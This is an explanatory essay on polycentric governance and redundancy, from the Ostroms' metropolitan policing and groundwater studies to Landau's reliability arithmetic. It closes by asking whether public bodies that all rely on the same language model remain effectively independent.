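# Polycentric Governance and Redundancy: Whether Many Decision Centers Stay Independent When They Share AI

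## Why would anyone defend overlapping government?

Dozens of public bodies usually govern an American metropolitan area at once. A family in the suburbs of Los Angeles may elect a city council and a county board, pay taxes to a school district and a water district, and rely on a mosquito abatement district whose borders match none of the others. State police patrol the highways, and a federal agency delivers the mail. No single office is responsible for the whole region. Political scientists call this kind of arrangement polycentric governance because it has many centers of decision.

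*The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) summarizes American reformers' standard diagnosis of metropolitan government before disputing it. The reformers saw "too many governments and not enough government." They complained of "duplication of functions" and "overlapping jurisdictions," called the political map a "crazy-quilt pattern," and concluded that cities acting for themselves could never solve regional problems. They wanted to merge these governments into one large government with a single dominant center, which the political scientist Robert Wood had recently named Gargantua, after Rabelais's giant.

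Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) traced the case against overlapping government to a reform movement that campaigned for "efficiency and economy." When its members saw two public bodies serving the same area, they inferred that both were doing the same work, presumed that this was wasteful, and recommended a merger. Ostrom rejected the presumption of waste. Agencies may offer similar services that differ in ways that matter to different groups of people. The FBI and a city police force both investigate crimes, for example, but the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of the city police.

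Ostrom also found an older assumption behind the charge of chaos. In 1885, long before his presidency, Woodrow Wilson wrote that "there is always a centre of power" in any system of government, and he set scholars the task of finding it. A scholar who assumes this and finds no center in Los Angeles will report chaos. Ostrom replied that real chaos does not last. If a pattern of government persists for decades, some order must hold it together, and scholars have to understand that order before judging it. This is a fair point about method, but it does not show that the order is good, since a bad order can also persist. Ostrom said he did not assume that every polycentric system is efficient.

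A stronger argument for consolidation is that separate cities may fail to deal with problems they share. In the full text of the 1961 article, which Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), the three authors granted that no city has much reason to pay for clean air that its neighbors will breathe, especially when firms in the neighboring cities escape the same cost. Each city can excuse its inaction by pointing at the others. *The Local Government Boundary Problem in Metropolitan Areas*, a much-cited critique, adds the problem of fiscal disparities, since a boundary that defines a local electorate also defines a tax base. It concludes that the American system of local government provides no means of dealing with regional problems. Anyone who defends overlapping government has to answer this objection as well as the cruder one about waste.

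Hostility to overlap extends beyond city government. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, trace it at the Pentagon from Robert McNamara, the defense secretary of the 1960s, who built a budgeting system partly to eliminate redundancy, to Donald Rumsfeld, who held that a person doing a redundant task contributes nothing to defense. The law professor Michael Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), describes the same attitude as dominant among academics who write about federal programs. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to combine all the anti-poverty programs into cash grants. A 2010 federal statute requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, to search for duplication every year. Its first report found 82 federal programs to ensure teacher quality and 47 for employment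 and job training. Its sixteenth, the *2026 Annual Report* (2026), counts 610 open proposals, 97 of them new, and puts the gains from earlier action at about $774.3 billion. That total combines cost savings with extra revenue, so it does not measure what duplication costs, but it does show that the reformers' presumption against overlap is now ordinary official practice.

### The three replies

Three groups of writers have replied to this presumption, each with a different opponent in view and a different benefit to claim.

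The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout replied to the metropolitan reformers in a 1961 article. (Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, joined the work later and did much of the research that made it famous.) The three men argued that people in different places want different things from government, and that public services come in different sizes. A playground matters to a neighborhood, while smog covers a whole basin, so a government sized for one will suit the other badly. They thought a single metropolitan government was a sensible size for harbors, airports, mass transit and imported water, but would be so clumsy at anything smaller that residents might wait two or three years for a sidewalk even when they paid for it themselves. They thought a region could serve both kinds of need with many governments of different sizes that compete, sign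 contracts with one another and take their disputes to court.

In a 1969 article on redundancy in government, Martin Landau, also a political scientist, argued against an ideal of good administration. The article opens with Landau as a frightened passenger on an airliner that had to make an emergency landing because of a rudder problem. The pilot later explained that the danger had been smaller than it seemed because other features of the aircraft could make up for the damaged part. Administrators did not have such spare features in mind when they designed public agencies. Landau wrote that for the "public administration rationalist," the best organization has units that are "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable" (quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a 2022 post on Acquisition Talk, a blog about military purchasing).

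In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argued that an organization with the bare minimum of parts cannot detect its own errors, and that a plan in operation is an experiment from which nothing can be learned without a rival plan to compare it with. He therefore claimed that having several agencies work on one problem would leave fewer failures undetected. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration. They accepted that cost matters, but argued that it makes sense to ask whether an organization could do its job more cheaply only after one knows that it does the job at all. They also argued that in the leanest organization, a single failed part can bring down the rest.

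The oldest answer is James Madison's. He wrote *The Federalist* with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay in 1787 and 1788 to defend the draft of the United States Constitution. Madison feared factions, meaning groups whose members share an interest opposed to the rights of others or to the common good. He argued that a republic with a great many factions protects against domination because it is hard for any one of them to rule the rest.

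Ostrom counted Madison and Hamilton as theorists of polycentricity because their federalism and separation of powers meet its definition, though neither man used the word "polycentric". As far as Ostrom knew, the word came into use with the essays Michael Polanyi collected in *The Logic of Liberty* in 1951. Ostrom contrasted the two men with Thomas Hobbes, who held that every commonwealth needs an ultimate authority that makes the law and so stands above it. Ostrom inferred that reformers who replace many centers with one give up the possibility of an enforceable constitution. This warning has some force for whole states, but it applies only loosely to merging suburbs, because a united Los Angeles would still have to obey state and federal courts.

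### The terms

A center is a body with authority to make decisions for some group. The Pasadena city council, a county air pollution control district, a state court and a legislature are all centers. A private firm that sweeps Pasadena's streets under contract is not a center, because it has no authority over the residents.

A polycentric system has many decision centers with limited, overlapping authority. They adjust to one another under common rules, and none has final control. In southern California, for instance, cities that pump water from the same underground basin have taken their conflicting claims to the state courts, which can settle the dispute without gaining the power to run the cities. Ostrom took the importance of common rules to the definition from Polanyi, and admitted in 1972 that he and his co-authors had neglected them in 1961.

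In a monocentric system, one office or body has final authority to make and enforce the rules. Hobbes's sovereign is the pure case. Real governments mix monocentric and polycentric forms, and Ostrom noted that one metropolitan area can contain both. A big central city that provides most services to its residents is nearly monocentric within its limits, while a dozen small governments may serve a neighboring suburb.

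Redundancy means having more capacity for a task than is needed when nothing goes wrong. A stock of spare parts is the simplest example. Landau and Chisholm recount how Chrysler installed an assembly line in 1983 that followed Japanese practice by eliminating its parts inventory, which had looked like waste on ordinary days. Within weeks, a strike at some plants idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, and the company lost tens of millions of dollars.

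Duplication is several units doing the same task. In the 1950s the US Air Force developed a medium-range missile called Thor while the Army developed one called Jupiter, and a general remarked that they were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." Blanken and Lepore treat this as plain waste and attribute it to each service's wish to expand. Units can also perform the same task by different means. Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each have delivered a devastating nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, but a defense that stopped the bombers would not have stopped the submarines. Two copies of one missile offer much less protection against failure, since a design flaw would ground both.

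Units overlap when they have different main tasks but can partly stand in for one another, as other controls did for the rudder on Landau's flight. Doran reports an example from the legal scholars who defend redundancy. The food-stamp program exists to feed people, and the earned income tax credit adds to the incomes of low-paid workers through the tax system, but both relieve poverty. If one fails a poor family, the other may still reach it. The scholars add that the success or failure of one program should be independent of the other's. Their whole defense depends on this assumption about how the two programs work in practice, and no statute can guarantee it.

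### Independence in law and in fact

Formal independence is easy to confuse with effective independence. A center is formally independent if other centers cannot legally command it. It is effectively independent to the degree that its judgments and errors do not share causes with theirs.

Suppose three neighboring cities must each decide how large to build their storm drains. Each has its own council, budget and vote, and none can legally overrule another. All three hire the same engineering consultant, whose rainfall table contains a mistake, and after separate deliberations all three build drains that are too small. The cities are formally independent, but on the question of rainfall they have almost no effective independence. A resident who compared the three to check whether her own had chosen well would see no disagreement to alert her to the mistake.

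An early form of this distinction appears in the 1961 article. Ostrom and his co-authors defined a polycentric system by centers that are "formally independent of each other," and then called it "an empirical question in particular cases" whether the centers actually function independently. They had in mind a somewhat different kind of dependence from the one in the storm drain example, the kind that arises when cities compete, make contracts and submit disputes to a mediator. They welcomed it because it makes separate governments into a system. Cities can bargain every week and still form their own opinions about whether a bridge is safe, while cities that never communicate may hold the same false opinion because their engineers read the same faulty manual. Neither cooperation nor a lack of contact therefore proves whether centers judge independently.

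Ostrom came closer to the danger in 1972, when he wrote about political bosses. In the late nineteenth century, the head of a party machine could decide who won office across a city, and sometimes a state, and the winners then took his orders. Ostrom observed that a boss who controlled every center would make a formally polycentric system monocentric without changing its constitution. He thought no machine had ever done this for the United States as a whole, because a boss would have had to capture so many separate and overlapping offices. But a boss can be caught giving orders, whereas nobody gave any to the three cities with the undersized drains.

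Language models now raise the same problem as a shared consultant. A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text until it can produce fluent text of its own. It can answer questions, summarize a case file or draft an ordinance, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The developer is the company that trains the model, and its choices in training shape how the model tends to answer. The supplier is the firm from which a public body gets the model. This may be the developer or a software company that has built another company's model into a program for, say, processing building permits. Two cities that buy from rival suppliers may therefore rely on the same model without knowing it. Suppose every council, court, district and agency in a metropolitan area keeps its charter and legal powers but uses the same model to sort its complaints, weigh its options and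 check its work. How much of the fit, the detection of failures and the protection against domination would remain?

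## How does polycentric governance work, and what do its studies show?

The Ostroms' theory is mainly about matching a government's territory to the people its services affect. It starts with public goods such as cleaner air, which nobody can sell to one household and withhold from the next. Private firms therefore have little reason to supply them, so governments do, using tax money. In their 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom and colleagues pointed out that a community's boundary can be used to exclude outsiders from a public good. Some towns near New York City, for example, kept their beaches for residents, whose taxes presumably paid for the upkeep. If a government's territory includes everyone a service affects, and nobody else, then the same people vote on the service, pay for it and enjoy it.

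The three men set out four tests for drawing such a boundary. First, the territory should be large enough to control the problem. Pasadena's severe smog covered much of southern California, so the counties formed air pollution control districts, and the state took on more of the work when the counties also proved too small. Second, the territory should suit efficient production. A machine that paints center stripes, for example, is worth its cost only if it paints a great many of them. Third, the territory should include everyone affected and no one else, since three million voters are too many to plan one playground. Fourth, residents should decide for themselves whether to form a government. American states usually put this test first by requiring a local petition and vote.

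These tests often conflict. No region can create a separate government for every service, and a boundary that fits today will stop fitting as people move. Much of the theory is therefore about what governments do when their boundaries don't fit.

### Buying a service without producing it

One remedy is to separate provision from production. A government provides a service by deciding what its residents will have and arranging to pay for it, and whoever does the work produces it. Lakewood, a suburb of Los Angeles, became a city in 1954 and contracted with the county for municipal services instead of hiring its own staff. Other new cities copied it. The county sold police protection at a stated price per unit, defined as one patrol car on continuous duty with its supporting services. The patrol was a commodity that the county sold to the city, but it remained a public good within the city because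 it protected everyone there, whether or not they had paid. A large organization could therefore produce the service while a small community controlled it.

A city that disliked the county's terms could hire a neighboring city or a private firm, or do the work itself, whereas a neighborhood inside a big city cannot change its supplier. In the Lakewood cities, the chief administrative officer came to act like a large company's buyer, seeking more suppliers to get better terms. Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture in economics, adds two other sources of pressure. Small and medium-sized cities monitor performance and costs better than large ones, and residents who dislike what they get can move to a town that suits them better, which Tiebout's followers call voting with one's feet.

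According to the 1961 article, this rivalry is suited only to services whose effects stay inside the boundary, and it requires neighbors who are close enough to compare and who publish how they perform. Comparison also requires some difference between neighbors. If every city in the county bought the same patrol package, run from the same manual, residents could compare the bills but could not tell whether the manual was any good.

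Contracting also has drawbacks. Nobody can measure the value of police protection as a firm measures profit, so suppliers may compete through side payments to the officials who choose them. A county could also subsidize its bids with money meant for welfare, and in Los Angeles the grand jury examined the county's accounts to prevent this. The authors also conceded that a city that relies on an outside supplier may know less about its own affairs, because the employees answer to the supplier.

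### Cooperation, courts and their side effects

Governments cooperate most easily when they all run the same risk. Any town may have a fire that its own engines cannot put out, so neighboring towns readily promise to help one another. Cooperating on water was harder. Los Angeles built Southern California's first great aqueduct alone, then required its neighbors to merge with it if they wanted to share the water. Opposition to these terms blocked any further project of that kind. When the region needed water from the Colorado River, the cities negotiated through the League of California Cities, where none of them was in charge, and created the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California to build the aqueduct. The district is a large, single-purpose government, and its members kept their own councils.

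If negotiation fails, a city can go to court or to the state. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought local officials preferred courts because a judge decides one case at a time, on issues the parties define, whereas the state legislature may end local control of the whole subject.

Fear of that outcome has a side effect that the paper mentions but does not pursue. To avoid losing power, local officials settle their differences privately, and professional administrators agree on common standards that narrow the range of local practice. Information about disagreements tends to disappear. By cooperating well, the cities lose some of their effective independence, even though their charters do not change.

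In 1972 Vincent Ostrom gave three conditions for an efficient polycentric system. The units of government must match the scale of the effects they deal with, they must develop cooperative arrangements for joint work that benefits them all, and other decision makers must be available to resolve the conflicts that remain. He called these conditions necessary but did not say they were sufficient.

### Two kinds of order

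All three conditions require rules. A contract between two cities is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and a city can sue its neighbor only under a law that binds both. Ostrom later explained that he and his co-authors had equated politics with government, and government with the supply of services. As a result, their 1961 article neglected the question of who makes and enforces the rules that suppliers operate under.

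Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher whose work Ostrom drew on, distinguished two ways of organizing a social task. In a directed order, a superior commands subordinates and, in the extreme case, may order one to destroy another. In a spontaneous order, many independent elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Markets are the familiar example, but Polanyi also included the courts. Judges decide cases without taking instructions from one another, but they share legal concepts and methods of reasoning, and they must publish reasons that appellate judges and other lawyers can challenge. According to Ostrom, Polanyi assumed that some small group had to hold ultimate authority over the system of rules. But Ostrom argued that a constitution can make government polycentric too, so long as each body can impose limits on the others and no party machine captures them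 all.

Ostrom considered a polycentric system "spontaneous" only if people had reasons to create new units when they needed them, to enforce the rules, and to revise rules that worked badly. He thought people could revise the rules only if they understood what the rules did, which is a demanding condition.

Ostrom's case against a single hierarchy concerns information. Consider a chief who commands all the police in a region of five million people. She cannot visit every precinct, so she relies on reports from captains whose promotions depend on her opinion. She gets more reports than she can absorb, and the captains make them more favorable to please her. Her orders are then based on inaccurate information, and the results increasingly differ from what she expects. Ostrom wrote that a directed order escapes these limits only with an all-knowing observer at the top and perfectly obedient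 subordinates.

The argument is plausible, but it gives no size at which an organization runs into trouble, and a town of five thousand can have flatterers too. A small town's advantage is that its residents can compare it with a neighboring town. A resident who hears that slow police response is unavoidable can find out how quickly police arrive there. That benefit disappears if both towns rely on the same source for what is unavoidable.

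### What the police studies found

Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to merge small police departments because they thought large ones would be cheaper and better. Elinor Ostrom and her students at Indiana University tested this by comparing otherwise similar neighborhoods policed by governments of different sizes. In Indianapolis, for example, they compared three white, middle-class suburbs that had their own police with three adjoining neighborhoods of similar race and income policed by the city.

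In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Elinor Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared policing in two poor Black villages south of Chicago, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, with policing in three similar neighborhoods inside the city. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, while they estimated that Chicago spent over $500,000 on each neighborhood. Chicago's recruits took a 31-week course, while the village patrolmen earned less than two dollars an hour and had little formal training. The villages' police cars sat idle for long periods because repairs cost so much, and one lieutenant usually drove his own car to save his department money. The researchers asked about 200 village residents and nearly 300 city residents what their police had done for them and what they thought of it.

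| Percentage of residents who reported that | Two villages | Three Chicago neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| they had not been crime victims in the past year | 75 | 74 |
| fear of crime did not keep them at home | 58 | 45 |
| police arrived within five minutes | 60 | 48 |
| local police treat everyone equally under the law | 46 | 18 |
| local police look out for the average citizen | 56 | 36 |
| talking to local officials can get results | 53 | 33 |
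| it matters who wins local elections | 66 | 76 |

The villages did about as well on crime, and better on fairness and access, with roughly 7 percent of the money. That figure understates the cost of policing them, because the $40,000 leaves out the investigations and laboratory work the county sheriff did when they needed it. The answers about arrival times come from only 30 villagers and 44 city residents. The villagers had also lived in their homes longer, which may have made their answers more favorable, since people who dislike a place tend to leave it. Ostrom and Whitaker warned against generalizing from five neighborhoods to all Black neighborhoods. Still, reformers had predicted a large advantage for the richer and better-trained force, and no measure in the study showed one.

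Similar studies followed in other cities. Elinor Ostrom summed them up in her lecture, saying that no large centralized department had outperformed smaller departments in similar neighborhoods across the range of indicators. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* describes the research as a blow to the popular belief that consolidation was the only way to serve citizens effectively. That description seems fair, since the studies refuted the claim that consolidation is necessary, which is easier than showing that it is usually a mistake.

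In *Policing Metropolitan America*, Elinor Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker (1977) studied 80 metropolitan areas, drawn at random from the 200 that lay within one state and had fewer than 1.5 million people. They counted 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated burglaries and homicides, with two in one area and 91 in another. They interviewed police officials, inspected documents and recorded who did what for whom.

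The researchers found little of the duplication that reformers complained of. Agencies that patrolled the same ground usually divided it by time of day, type of road or clientele. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own borders. Small departments also put a larger share of their officers on the street. At 10 p.m., the typical department with 5 to 10 officers had fewer than 2,400 residents per officer on patrol, while the typical department with more than 150 officers had more than 4,200. The researchers cautioned that this did not prove small departments protected people better, since nobody had yet shown what extra patrols achieve.

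Parks (1982), in *Metropolitan Service Delivery Structure and Police Performance*, set out a way to connect the structure of these areas with results. His method compares similar departments by how much of two outputs, crimes solved by arrest and patrol units ready to answer calls, each produces with its officers, civilian staff and vehicles. This measure of technical efficiency leaves out fairness and responsiveness. Parks called the choice "justifiable, though uncomfortable," arguing that an inefficient department could do more for everyone at no extra cost.

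According to Elinor Ostrom, the most efficient departments in areas with many producers got more from the same resources than the efficient departments in areas with few. For radio communications and crime laboratories, areas did better with few producers. This fits the theory well because different services worked best at different scales. The best arrangement therefore had many patrol forces depending on a few laboratories. If a laboratory misidentifies a drug, the error affects every department that sends it samples of that drug. The researchers did not measure how often this happened. A language model that many departments rented to write reports or sort calls would be another shared service.

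### Groundwater

In earlier research for her 1965 dissertation, Elinor Ostrom studied a groundwater basin on the California coast. Water companies, cities and oil companies were pumping out water faster than nature replaced it, and seawater began to enter the basin. Each gallon that one of them took was lost to the others, and excluding anyone was difficult. She and Vincent Ostrom later named a resource with these two features a common-pool resource.

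The pumpers worked in several settings at once, whereas a monocentric remedy would have put the basin under one state office. They met every month in a private water association to argue about who was to blame and what to do, and they also faced each other in court. Then they went to the legislature, and eventually to the voters, to sponsor a special district for replenishing the basin. Ostrom observed that the same people behaved quite differently in each setting.

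The case illustrates Vincent Ostrom's correction about rules. The pumpers were fully independent of one another, and that independence led them to drain the basin. They needed a court whose rulings bound them all and, eventually, a new government whose territory matched the problem. This is a single case, and its participants had a lot of money at stake and could afford lawyers.

Laboratory experiments tested part of this account under more controlled conditions. Participants who drew on a common pool anonymously and without contact took too much from it. When the experimenters let them talk, with no means of enforcing promises, they took less and earned more, although standard game theory predicts that such talk will change nothing. Communication helps when people know what would be best for the group but fear that others will cheat, but it doesn't help in this way when everyone shares the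 same mistaken belief about the pool.

### The critics

In the 1990s, a group of scholars used the theory's own reasoning about government failure to argue against it. These neoconsolidationists, as Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2011) call them in *Quasimarket Failure*, argued that competition among local governments also fails, and that merging the governments serves a metropolitan area better. According to the paper, scholars of public choice, who apply economics to politics, had long assumed that such competition was efficient and largely ignored the challenge.

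The best-known evidence about citizens comes from a 1989 study by the political scientists William Lyons and David Lowery. They compared residents of similar neighborhoods in two Kentucky areas, Louisville, which then had many small governments, and Lexington, which had merged with its county. Residents of the small jurisdictions were no better informed about their local services, no more active and no more satisfied. People who do not know what their town provides can hardly leave it for one with better services. A defender can answer that competition between towns needs only a minority of attentive residents, such as those who are about to move anyway. That may be so, but it is a weaker claim than that small governments are closer and more responsive to their residents, and it does not fit well with the Chicago survey, in which villagers did find their officials more approachable.

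Boyne (1992) reviewed American research in *Local Government Structure and Performance* and concluded that areas with fragmented government spend less, while areas where a few units dominate spend more. Low spending may come from efficiency, or from a town's reluctance to pay for anything that might benefit its neighbors.

The Ostroms also do not solve the problem of unequal tax bases. Vincent Ostrom answered it with figures from *Serrano*, a lawsuit over school finance in California. Taxable property per pupil in the city of Los Angeles equaled the state average, and San Francisco was roughly level with Beverly Hills. The plaintiffs came from Baldwin Park, a poor suburb. Ostrom was right that central cities are not always worse off, but the same figures show that one suburb had far more property to tax than another, which is what critics of small jurisdictions complain of.

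His better reply was that towns cannot cure poverty and should not try, because only the national government can tax incomes on the necessary scale. Ostrom and Whitaker likewise wanted state and federal money distributed according to need. A higher government was available, as the theory requires, but it did not help the villages they studied. Phoenix and East Chicago Heights were too small and too poor to qualify for most federal police grants, and the only one open to them would have paid for a study of merging their forces with their neighbors'. When seven nearby towns applied together for a crime prevention program, they failed because none could raise the matching funds.

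Critics also accuse small governments of sorting people by race and class. Ostrom replied that the housing market does the sorting, and that big cities contain segregated neighborhoods too. He supported this with casual observation, and he acknowledged that residents with racial biases would act on them when choosing among towns. Ostrom and Whitaker had slightly more evidence. They found that villagers were no more likely than Chicago residents to prefer Black officials (about 20 percent of each group did), so self-government had not made them more separatist. That finding doesn't show whether white suburbs kept Black families out, and they wrote that Black citizens rarely found housing there.

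Critics have stronger evidence on spillovers. Studies generally associate fragmented government with more sprawl, according to a Boston Fed survey of research. Each town decides how to use its own land, while the region bears the traffic and the cost of new roads. This association does not establish that fragmentation causes sprawl, since spreading suburbs also create new towns. A polycentric system may include a regional planning agency, but defenders still have to explain why towns would give it real control of land when each gains by keeping that control.

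Official opinion still moved some way toward the Ostroms' view. In 1974, the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (ACIR), a federal advisory body, was urging states to discourage the creation of small new governments. In a later report, it favored variety and local choice, and observed that citizens had seldom voted to abolish much of their local government when they had the chance. Those votes show that people like having their own town, but not whether they like it for its good service or its protected tax base.

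The last complaint is that nobody can tell what counts as polycentric. Ostrom raised much of the difficulty himself. He asked whether an irrigation district that supplies city services is a municipality, whether the Postal Service is part of metropolitan government, and whether the League of California Cities, which did much to bring water to Los Angeles, was a council of governments. He also applied the term to markets, courts, constitutions, party competition and public services. Readers mistook the theory for a market model, and he had to explain that it was not.

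The theory also risks being circular. Its defenders can explain a system's success by saying that its units matched their problems, and its failure by saying that they did not. Ostrom saw this danger and wanted researchers to settle such disputes with predictions that could turn out false, and to treat every merger as an experiment. The police studies best met that request because they replaced the general word "polycentric" with things that researchers can count. Parks listed several, including the number of producers, the share of the population that the largest one serves, and the extent of duplication.

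One of his measures, called "independence," is the proportion of people who receive a service from an agency of their own local government. It measures formal independence, so it would be the same even if two departments sent their recruits to the same academy, followed the same manual and made the same mistakes.

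## How can unreliable agencies make a reliable government?

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that were mostly working. Landau assumed that every agency will fail at some point, and he wanted to know how a government made up of such agencies could keep going. His model was the airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder, which he thought was reliable because it was "a very redundant system."

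### Chains and backups

Landau extended the argument from aircraft to agencies with a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had asked whether an engineer could build a machine more reliable than its components. Early computers contained thousands of parts, any of which might give a wrong signal. Von Neumann's design sends each signal down a bundle of wires instead of one, has several components perform each step, and passes the results through devices that take a majority vote. This keeps a few wrong signals from spreading. If each component's error rate is low enough, adding copies can make a wrong final answer as unlikely as the designer wants.

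If three components each err one time in ten, independently of one another, the majority errs only when at least two of them do. Exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three err with probability 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. With five such components, it is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But voting makes things worse if the components are wrong more often than right. Three that each err six times in ten produce a wrong majority about 65 percent of the time.

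Engineers had an economic reason to use redundancy. According to the Bell Labs paper *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), improving every block of equipment in a large digital system may be uneconomical, while some redundancy can make the whole system highly reliable even if the blocks are not. Landau conceded that a fail-safe system might cost too much, but he stressed that it takes only "arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk).

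Agencies seldom vote as von Neumann's components do. More often they depend on one another or stand in for one another, and the arithmetic for these two arrangements is simpler. Suppose a city's flood warning passes through three offices. One reads the river gauges, one decides whether to issue an alert, and one sends it out. Each office fails with probability *p* = 0.10, and residents get the warning only if all three work. If the failures are independent, a chain of *n* offices succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for three offices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The chain fails 27.1 percent of the time, although each office fails only 10 percent of the time. Long chains do badly even with excellent parts. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, which succeeds only about 37 percent of the time.

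Now suppose that each office does the whole job by itself, and that one warning is enough. Residents go without a warning only if all the offices fail, which happens with probability *p*^*n*, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for three offices. The same three offices fail once in 1,000 times as backups, compared with 271 times in 1,000 as a chain. Doran quotes a similar calculation from a 1973 article by Landau, who started with a system that fails once in 100 tries. Two such systems fail together once in 10,000 tries, three once in a million, and four once in a hundred million.

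The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one flood would close all three offices, the backups give no protection against it. Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, developed the theory most fully in *Parallel Systems* (1985). He showed that backups can still improve reliability when their failures are partly linked, but by less than the formula predicts.

Where the backups go also matters. If the city gives each office in the chain its own backup, a stage fails only when both of its offices do, which is one time in 100, and the warning gets through with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970. If the city instead sets up two complete chains side by side, it pays for the same six offices, but the probability is only 0.927, because a failure at the gauges in one chain and at the transmitter in the other is enough to stop both. This supports Landau and Chisholm's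 advice that managers look for the failures that would destroy a program and put the redundancy there. They pointed out that a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems because losing its position could lead to the loss of the whole aircraft.

Each additional backup also reduces the chance of failure by less. With *p* = 0.10, a second office cuts it by 0.09, a third by 0.009 and a fourth by 0.0009. If a missed warning costs $100 million and an office costs $5 million, the second office is worth adding because it saves $9 million on average, but the third would save only $900,000. If a missed warning costs $1 billion, the third is worth adding too. Landau and Chisholm granted that there is an optimal amount to spend on reliability, but thought managers usually stop well short of it. They asked whether the checks that might have prevented the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* could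 have cost more than the accident, which they put at $3.2 billion or more.

Blanken and Lepore separate cases in which a government needs only the best result from its units from cases in which it uses everything they produce. In the second kind of case, additional units are not backups. The US Army entered the Second World War with five armored divisions and raised the number to sixteen. If the war plan needed all sixteen, none of them was spare. Similarly, if each of the 47 job-training programs that the GAO counted serves different people, a worker whose program fails has no backup.

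### Errors that nobody sees

Landau worried more about failures that go unnoticed than about visible ones, where a backup is most obviously useful. In a lean organization, one unit does each task and usually also reports on how it went, so nobody has another result to compare with the report. A pilot with one navigation system has to believe it. If there are two and they disagree, the pilot knows that at least one is wrong. With three, the odd reading usually identifies the faulty system, even if the pilot has no other way to learn the true position.

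Acquisition Talk gives rocket launches as a government example. The Pentagon paid United Launch Alliance an average of over $400 million per launch, and this was taken to be the cost of reaching space until its rival SpaceX offered launches to low orbit for under $100 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because many military satellites go to higher orbits that are harder to reach. Even so, a careful audit of United Launch Alliance might have shown only that it spent the money it charged.

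People also have reasons to hide errors. Landau and Chisholm describe a Vietnam War episode in which the *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, telephoned the American consul there, who denied it, and that evening Rusk denounced the newspaper for its lying stories. Weeks later the consul admitted to the reporter Tom Wicker that the story was true. The consul had been able to tell from Rusk's question which answer he wanted. This resembles Vincent Ostrom's warning about subordinates who tell a chief what she would like to hear, but it adds a complication for Landau, because Rusk had a second, accurate source and chose to believe his own subordinate instead.

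Franklin Roosevelt made better use of rival sources by keeping his agencies' jurisdictions overlapping, encouraging them to compete, and checking official reports against private ones. Critics called his administration sloppy, but Landau and Chisholm replied that the mess protected him from self-deception. They wanted organizations to routinely do something similar by having independent experts look for weaknesses in a plan before it goes into effect. They thought professional football teams already work this way, with one coach on the field and another high in the stands, so that one can catch what the other misses.

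### The Constitution as a redundant system

Landau saw the same principle in the United States Constitution. Two legislative houses must approve a bill, and courts can strike down a law that both houses and the president have approved. Most Americans live under a state government and a national government that can both tax them, prosecute them and pay for their roads. Landau thought this duplication, which an efficiency expert would see as waste, helped explain why the system had lasted so long. Redundancy, he wrote, lets a whole system "sustain severe local injuries and still function creditably." Madison wanted to divide power to guard against domination, but Landau's interpretation does not depend on what Madison intended.

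The interpretation groups together arrangements that work in opposite ways. Federalism often provides backups. If Congress ignores a pollutant, California can still restrict it. The two houses of Congress form a chain, since a bill dies if either house rejects it, and judicial review adds another link. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson 2013) describes the usual view that such chains make laws rarer and more moderate because every body with a veto must get some concession. A second chamber therefore makes a legislature more reliable at avoiding bad laws, but less reliable at acting when it needs to, such as during an epidemic.

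In *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that two houses need considerably more time and effort to reach decisions than one house using the same voting rule. Depending on how the interest groups in each house overlap, the two houses may do no more than a simple majority in one house would, or they may come close to requiring unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock find the extra effort hard to justify unless the houses represent people on significantly different bases. If the same voters in the same districts elected both houses, the second would mostly repeat the first's work, including its mistakes.

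### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built this difference into Landau's theory using two terms from statistics. An agency makes a type I error when it takes an action it should not have taken, and a type II error when it fails to take an action it should have taken. Landau's formula for backups covers only type II errors, but an agency that can act without anyone's agreement can also do harm without it.

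Suppose an agency wrongly approves one in ten bad proposals and wrongly rejects one in ten good ones. Three independent agencies with these error rates give the following results under different rules.

| Rule | Chance that a bad proposal goes ahead | Chance that a good proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three can act | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.028 | 0.028 |
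| All three must agree | 0.001 | 0.271 |

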